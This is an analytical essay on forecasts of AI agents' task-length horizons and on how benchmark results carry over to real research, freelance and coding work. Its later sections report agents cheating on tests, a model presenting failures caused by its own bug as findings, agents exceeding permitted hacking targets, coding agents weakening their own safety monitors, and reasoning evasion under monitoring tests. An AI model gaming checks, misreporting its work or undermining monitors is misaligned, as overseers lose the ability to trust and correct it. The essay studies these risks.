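On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours and that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 because growth might have sped up.

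Seven weeks later, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours with ten months left in the year. The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the length would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

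By November, the best public models could do tasks about a work week long. If that means roughly 40 hours, it is at the upper end of the January forecast and less than half of the March guess. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 52 hours by New Year. This comparison is provisional because the November tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind and companies have stronger models they haven't released. Still, the January forecast seems to have been too low and the March guess too high.

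The older trend has been less accurate. Suppose someone had started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's length of one hour in February 2025 and assumed that length would double every seven months.

| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Measured on Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1 h 13 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | 1 h 42 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 h 26 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 3 h | 11 h 59 min |
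| Claude Mythos Preview | Just under 4 h | 17.4 h |

Every model beat the prediction, by a factor that grew from less than two to more than four. In a backtest from Utah, all eight later models also landed above the earlier trend. If each had been equally likely to land above or below it, all eight would land above it about once in 256 times. The models share data and methods, so they aren't eight independent tests, but the results still make it hard to defend seven months as the current doubling time.

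Some forecasts predicted faster growth than actually occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might soon surpass people, included a curve for the 80% horizon. A commenter under tdo's post read it as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about one hour, and even Mythos Preview's, in April, was under four.

In February 2026, growth in the 80% horizon also seemed to be slowing. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6 lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, and suspected that its record 50% horizon was partly noise. Doubling every seven months from o3's 20 minutes would give about 55 minutes for Opus 4.6, which supports their view. Two months later, Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, nearly three times what that rate would give for April. The change of tasks after o3 may explain some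 of the difference. One or two models are too few to show whether growth has slowed.

### Extrapolations to 2027 and 2028

If the trend in the November update continues, models will reach 200-hour tasks in July 2027, a date that Kinniment and colleagues call naive. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3, doublings.

| Doubling time | 200-hour tasks, starting from 40 hours in November 2026 |
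| --- | --- |
| 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | End of July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | About the start of November 2027 |
| 7 months | End of March 2028 |

That would be five weeks of human work, though still on the tidy kind of task METR uses. The dates also depend on the starting point. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours, each date moves back by one doubling time.

*METR Time Horizons* calculated in early 2026 that horizons would reach about six months by early 2028 if the recent pace continued. Its best guess, however, was that growth would slow during 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Companies could expand reinforcement learning cheaply while it was a small part of the cost of training, but once it takes up a large share, each further expansion requires buying many more chips. Increasing the computation used per task runs into similar costs. Even with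 that slowdown, two years of fast growth would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have.

By November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in METR's measurements. The argument about cost still holds, but the date it gave for the slowdown was based on a guess about how quickly companies would use up the cheap gains. There is also a later limit, because the same post expects that continuing to expand computing power after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

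Longer tasks are also harder to train on. A model can attempt a ten-minute bug fix thousands of times and learn from each result. A task that takes days gives far fewer results for the same computing power, and it's harder to tell which early decision led to success or failure. Reinforcement learning works less well when success is slow to confirm, so growth could slow at the task lengths that the extrapolations now reach.

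Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to how people extend the curve. Some use ECI scores to estimate horizons for models METR hasn't measured, and they estimate 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI that show the length of tasks agents could do growing far more slowly between June and October. The estimate looks too high even by METR's own standards, since starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 8 hours by that date.

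Others expect growth to speed up again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was already speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

They now think AI that replaces a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Extending recent trends gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the measure. Their full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives February 2027 when they fit it to METR's assessment. These dates are for automating research, not for reaching a particular time horizon, but automated research would presumably shorten the horizon's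 doubling time too. The forecast depends heavily on one assessment of one company, whose range of 1.3 to 3 times allows for much less acceleration.

Cotra gives a different reason to expect faster growth, one that doesn't depend on AI research. A one-hour task such as fixing a failing test is almost impossible to divide, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller ones. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some planning the work and others doing the pieces. Their time horizon could then rise very quickly, or stop being a useful measure. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggests instead measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it.

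Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from a shared sense of the whole that written tasks don't capture. Dividing six months of work cleanly enough for strangers to do it might also take two months. The projects described earlier provide evidence for both sides. Carlini's agents divided most of the work on a compiler among themselves, but needed a person to split up the work on the Linux kernel.

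## Whether benchmark results carry over to real work

The best public models can do tasks of about 40 hours on METR's November set. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, in late June 2027. It is tempting to conclude that agents will soon finish month-long projects alone. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do.
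2. Horizons will keep growing at about the recent rate.
3. Benchmark tasks resemble real work.
4. The success rate behind the horizon is high enough for people to use the results.

Over the range METR has tested, the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for agents, and agents' time horizons have kept growing so far. But the gains could be largely confined to tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Agents could also finish half of all month-long projects but leave users to check which ones had succeeded. There was little evidence on either point until 2026, but several organisations have now published results from work they needed done anyway.

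### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
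| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved a lot in seven months, but they still failed more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon. A 40-hour horizon would imply much better results, with about 89% success on a three-hour task if the curve had the same slope as METR's for Claude Mythos Preview.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The average success rate would therefore be a poor guide for a manager deciding how far to trust agents with either task.

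OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and this alone can change the average success rate. Suppose monitoring made up 10% of the tasks in March and 40% in October, and the rest was code for running models. If agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks in both months, the average would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

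In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and allows for supervision, so the announcement is compatible with the October figures and doesn't imply that agents usually finish three-day tasks alone.

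OpenAI's researchers still use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher's usage was worth $2,400 a day in October, and usage at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for about 46 agent-hours a day per researcher, an elevenfold increase. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. These figures show that researchers value agents, but they don't measure the quality of the output. In interviews, staff complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

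Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The estimate is evidence that agents do a growing share of real work, but it doesn't show that they can do it unattended.

Agents can speed up people's work even if they finish no tasks alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes experiments with experienced open-source developers. AI tools from early 2025 slowed the developers down, while newer ones seemed to speed them up substantially. METR could no longer measure by how much, because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

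### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. The agents may also have met the easier criteria, so 65% doesn't mean that two thirds of the job can be automated. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

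In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was assigned to test other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic test could easily have passed this work because the code ran and produced numbers, but a colleague would have asked why so many answers were missing.

Fable 5.1 failed differently on a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much into the chart that the point was lost. The agents generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

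Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a later run of the test met the employee standard. They included two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and the way Epoch chooses them hides some of the agents' progress. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once agents master them, agents will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they do more of Epoch's work.

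### Freelance projects and mergeable code

Results on freelance work are more encouraging. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds if judges consider its result at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a success rate of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

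A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues gives more detail on the 2025 results. The index used 240 projects in 23 fields. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or had faulty files. The reader posted the comment on 8 November 2026 and still treated 2.5% as the current record, a day before Anthropic published the 41.3% figure.

This is the best evidence that progress on benchmarks carries over to paid work. The projects are real, judges compare the results with a professional's, and the top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But the best agent still doesn't match the professional on most projects. A freelance project is also more self-contained than most jobs, because the client has already decided what they want and written it down.

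Real software work differs from many benchmarks because someone has to accept the code. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project, may reject a change that passes every test if it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or makes later changes harder. According to a March 2026 note listed in METR's progress report, many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged.

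Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would merge a model's code change. On version 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026 (*FrontierCode 2.0*), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. On the main part of the earlier version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.5% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The two versions aren't comparable, but the best models score about 50% on both.

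For that test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to avoid needless test files and unrelated cleanup, reuse existing code, and follow the project's conventions. The instructions resemble part of what the model receives in Codex, so they are a fair guide to how it behaves there. Users of other harnesses may have to write similar instructions.

The same model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that would challenge specialists, and 63.9% on OpenAI's internal database migration tasks. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, but a change to someone else's program also has to suit the people who will maintain it, which is harder to turn into a score for training.

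### Tasks that need judgment

Models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have still improved at such work. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps a design can meet METR's standard for competent work without being one METR would want to run.

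A trend line like the one for coding will be hard to draw for these skills, because each result takes an expert's time to judge, experts can disagree, and a verdict such as "borderline" can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz of METR also expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Judgment probably matters more as projects get longer. Fixing a bug in two hours is mostly a matter of finding the fault, but someone running a month-long project has to decide which approach to try first, when to abandon it and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. GPT-6 Astra misjudged a surprising result in Epoch's pilot experiment. In a month-long project, weeks of later work could build on an error like that.

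### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam quantifies the gap between benchmarks and real work by comparing time horizons at 80% success. The horizons that people extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon on the *AI 2027* scenario's curve is more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

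Naam's other ratio, 133, compares OpenAI's internal horizon with the doubtful 26.7-hour estimate for the best model from any company. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. If the 33-fold comparison uses the same internal figure, the extrapolated horizon for OpenAI's models is about 6.6 hours.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. With 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as the midpoints of the two groups of tasks, METR's logistic curve can be drawn through the two rates for each month.

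| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizon for October is 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, although it is extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more. On the benchmark side, a 50% horizon of 40 hours with Mythos Preview's slope gives an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, close to Naam's 6.6. So Naam's arithmetic holds up. At 50% success, the gap between the benchmark and October horizons is smaller, about 18-fold.

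The growth rates also depend on the success rate chosen. In this calculation, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about 19 months, which supports Naam's claim that real-world progress lags far behind the forecasts. But its 50% horizon doubled in about five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. Changes in what researchers delegate could have affected both growth rates.

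Much of the gap may arise because the horizons are based on different people's working times. METR times newcomers to a project, and on some of its own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, adjusting for the same difference would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. But a few jobs at METR are weak evidence for such a large correction. The correction also changes little for employers, who care about how long their own staff would take.

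Some real requests are also impossible or too vague to complete, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a tenth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes, still far below 7 hours.

The ratio of 33 also overstates the difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes OpenAI's 12 minutes. The difference in difficulty is therefore closer to that between 30 minutes and 6.6 hours, a ratio of 13. This assumes that OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has tested.

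The benchmark figures are also uncertain. Naam's extrapolated horizons are estimates from ECI scores, not METR measurements. If METR's human times are systematically off by as much as ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, that error alone could put the gap anywhere between about 14 and 76.

For public models, Epoch's index doesn't support another possible reply, that OpenAI's data miss the best agents because Anthropic is far ahead. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared the top score with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Unreleased models could differ more.

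OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra since October, and the newest models would presumably do better. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months even at the current pace METR measures, so one new release won't have closed it.

These replies weaken Naam's case that the benchmark charts are simply wrong, because tasks got easier for agents both on benchmarks and inside OpenAI during 2026. But they don't show that benchmark tasks closely resemble real work. A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can give an agent a week of its own engineers' work and expect a 50% chance of success.

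### What success rate is enough

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a person would need time *T* for a task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes time *r*. If the agent fails, the person does the task from the beginning. Trying the agent first then takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*T* of the person's time on average, so it saves time only if

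*r* < *pT*

| Task | Chance of success | Checking must take less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours | 46% (OpenAI, October) | 1 h 23 min |
| 6 hours | 35% (OpenAI, October) | 2 h 6 min |
| 160 hours | 50% (a 160-hour horizon) | 80 h |
| 160 hours | 6% (OpenAI's October curve, extended) | 9 h |

This explains how researchers can get a lot out of agents that fail more than half the time. A person can often tell within minutes whether a three-hour job went well. The last row extrapolates the curve far beyond its data, but if an agent finishes only one month-long project in 18, almost any serious review takes more time than the agent saves.

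The formula leaves out the value of failed work, which Epoch found can still be a useful start. Including it would favour using the agent. The formula also leaves out the cost of the agent's tokens and the delay when a week-long run produces nothing useful. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they accept a bad result with probability *e* and the damage takes *D* hours to repair, then *r* + *eD* must be less than *pT*.

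Even expert reviewers miss errors. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others. Mathematics is easier to check than most work, and this batch had many readers, whereas a month of changes to a company's private code might have only one.

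So the success rate an agent needs depends on how its work is checked. A 50% chance of success is enough for a project with a thorough set of independent tests, like Carlini's compiler, but too low for one whose code somebody has to read line by line.

### Cheating in a run that nobody watched

Checking an agent's work takes longer if the agent may have tried to fool the check, for example by editing a test or copying an answer. A user watching the run might see this happen, but one who returns after three days sees a finished program and a list of passed tests, which look the same whether or not the agent cheated.

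Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates from 25 test scenarios in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table also shows what these rates could mean for a user. If an agent honestly completes a share *s* of its tasks and cheats successfully on a share *c*, then *c*/(*s* + *c*) of the results that pass the check are false.

| Model | Runs with cheating | False results if it honestly completes 30% of tasks | If it honestly completes 10% |
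| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 12% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 21% | 44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 63% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 68% | 86% |

The last two columns assume that every cheat gets past the user's check, so they are a worst case. Gray Swan's scenarios are also safety tests, and agents may cheat less in ordinary work. But the difference between the two columns doesn't depend on the exact rates. Agents have fewer honest successes on harder tasks, which usually include long unattended projects, so a larger share of the results that pass are false.

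Benchmark scores do little to predict this. In OpenAI's comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the coding benchmark DeepSWE (73.8% and 74.1%). A company's record also doesn't reliably predict how its next model will behave. In SWE-Marathon, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a way around the tests more often than its rivals from Google and Anthropic, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table.

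OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards, to see whether they would go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In October, however, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An agent that can change its own monitoring can also make the record of its run less reliable.

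Reading the agent's written reasoning afterwards may also become less reliable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where it told the models to evade monitoring. On simpler tasks, Astra had more control over what it wrote and needed fewer written steps. It still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

Even low rates of cheating add up over a month of work. A 160-hour project contains 80 two-hour pieces. If an agent cheated on each piece independently at the rate Gray Swan reported for it, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 47% chance of cheating at least once, and Fable 5.2 a 96% chance. Fable 5.2 would cheat on about three of the 80 pieces on average. A user who thoroughly checked 20 pieces at random would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one of those three. Tests that the agent can neither see nor change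 cover more of the project for less effort, but someone has to write them before the run starts.
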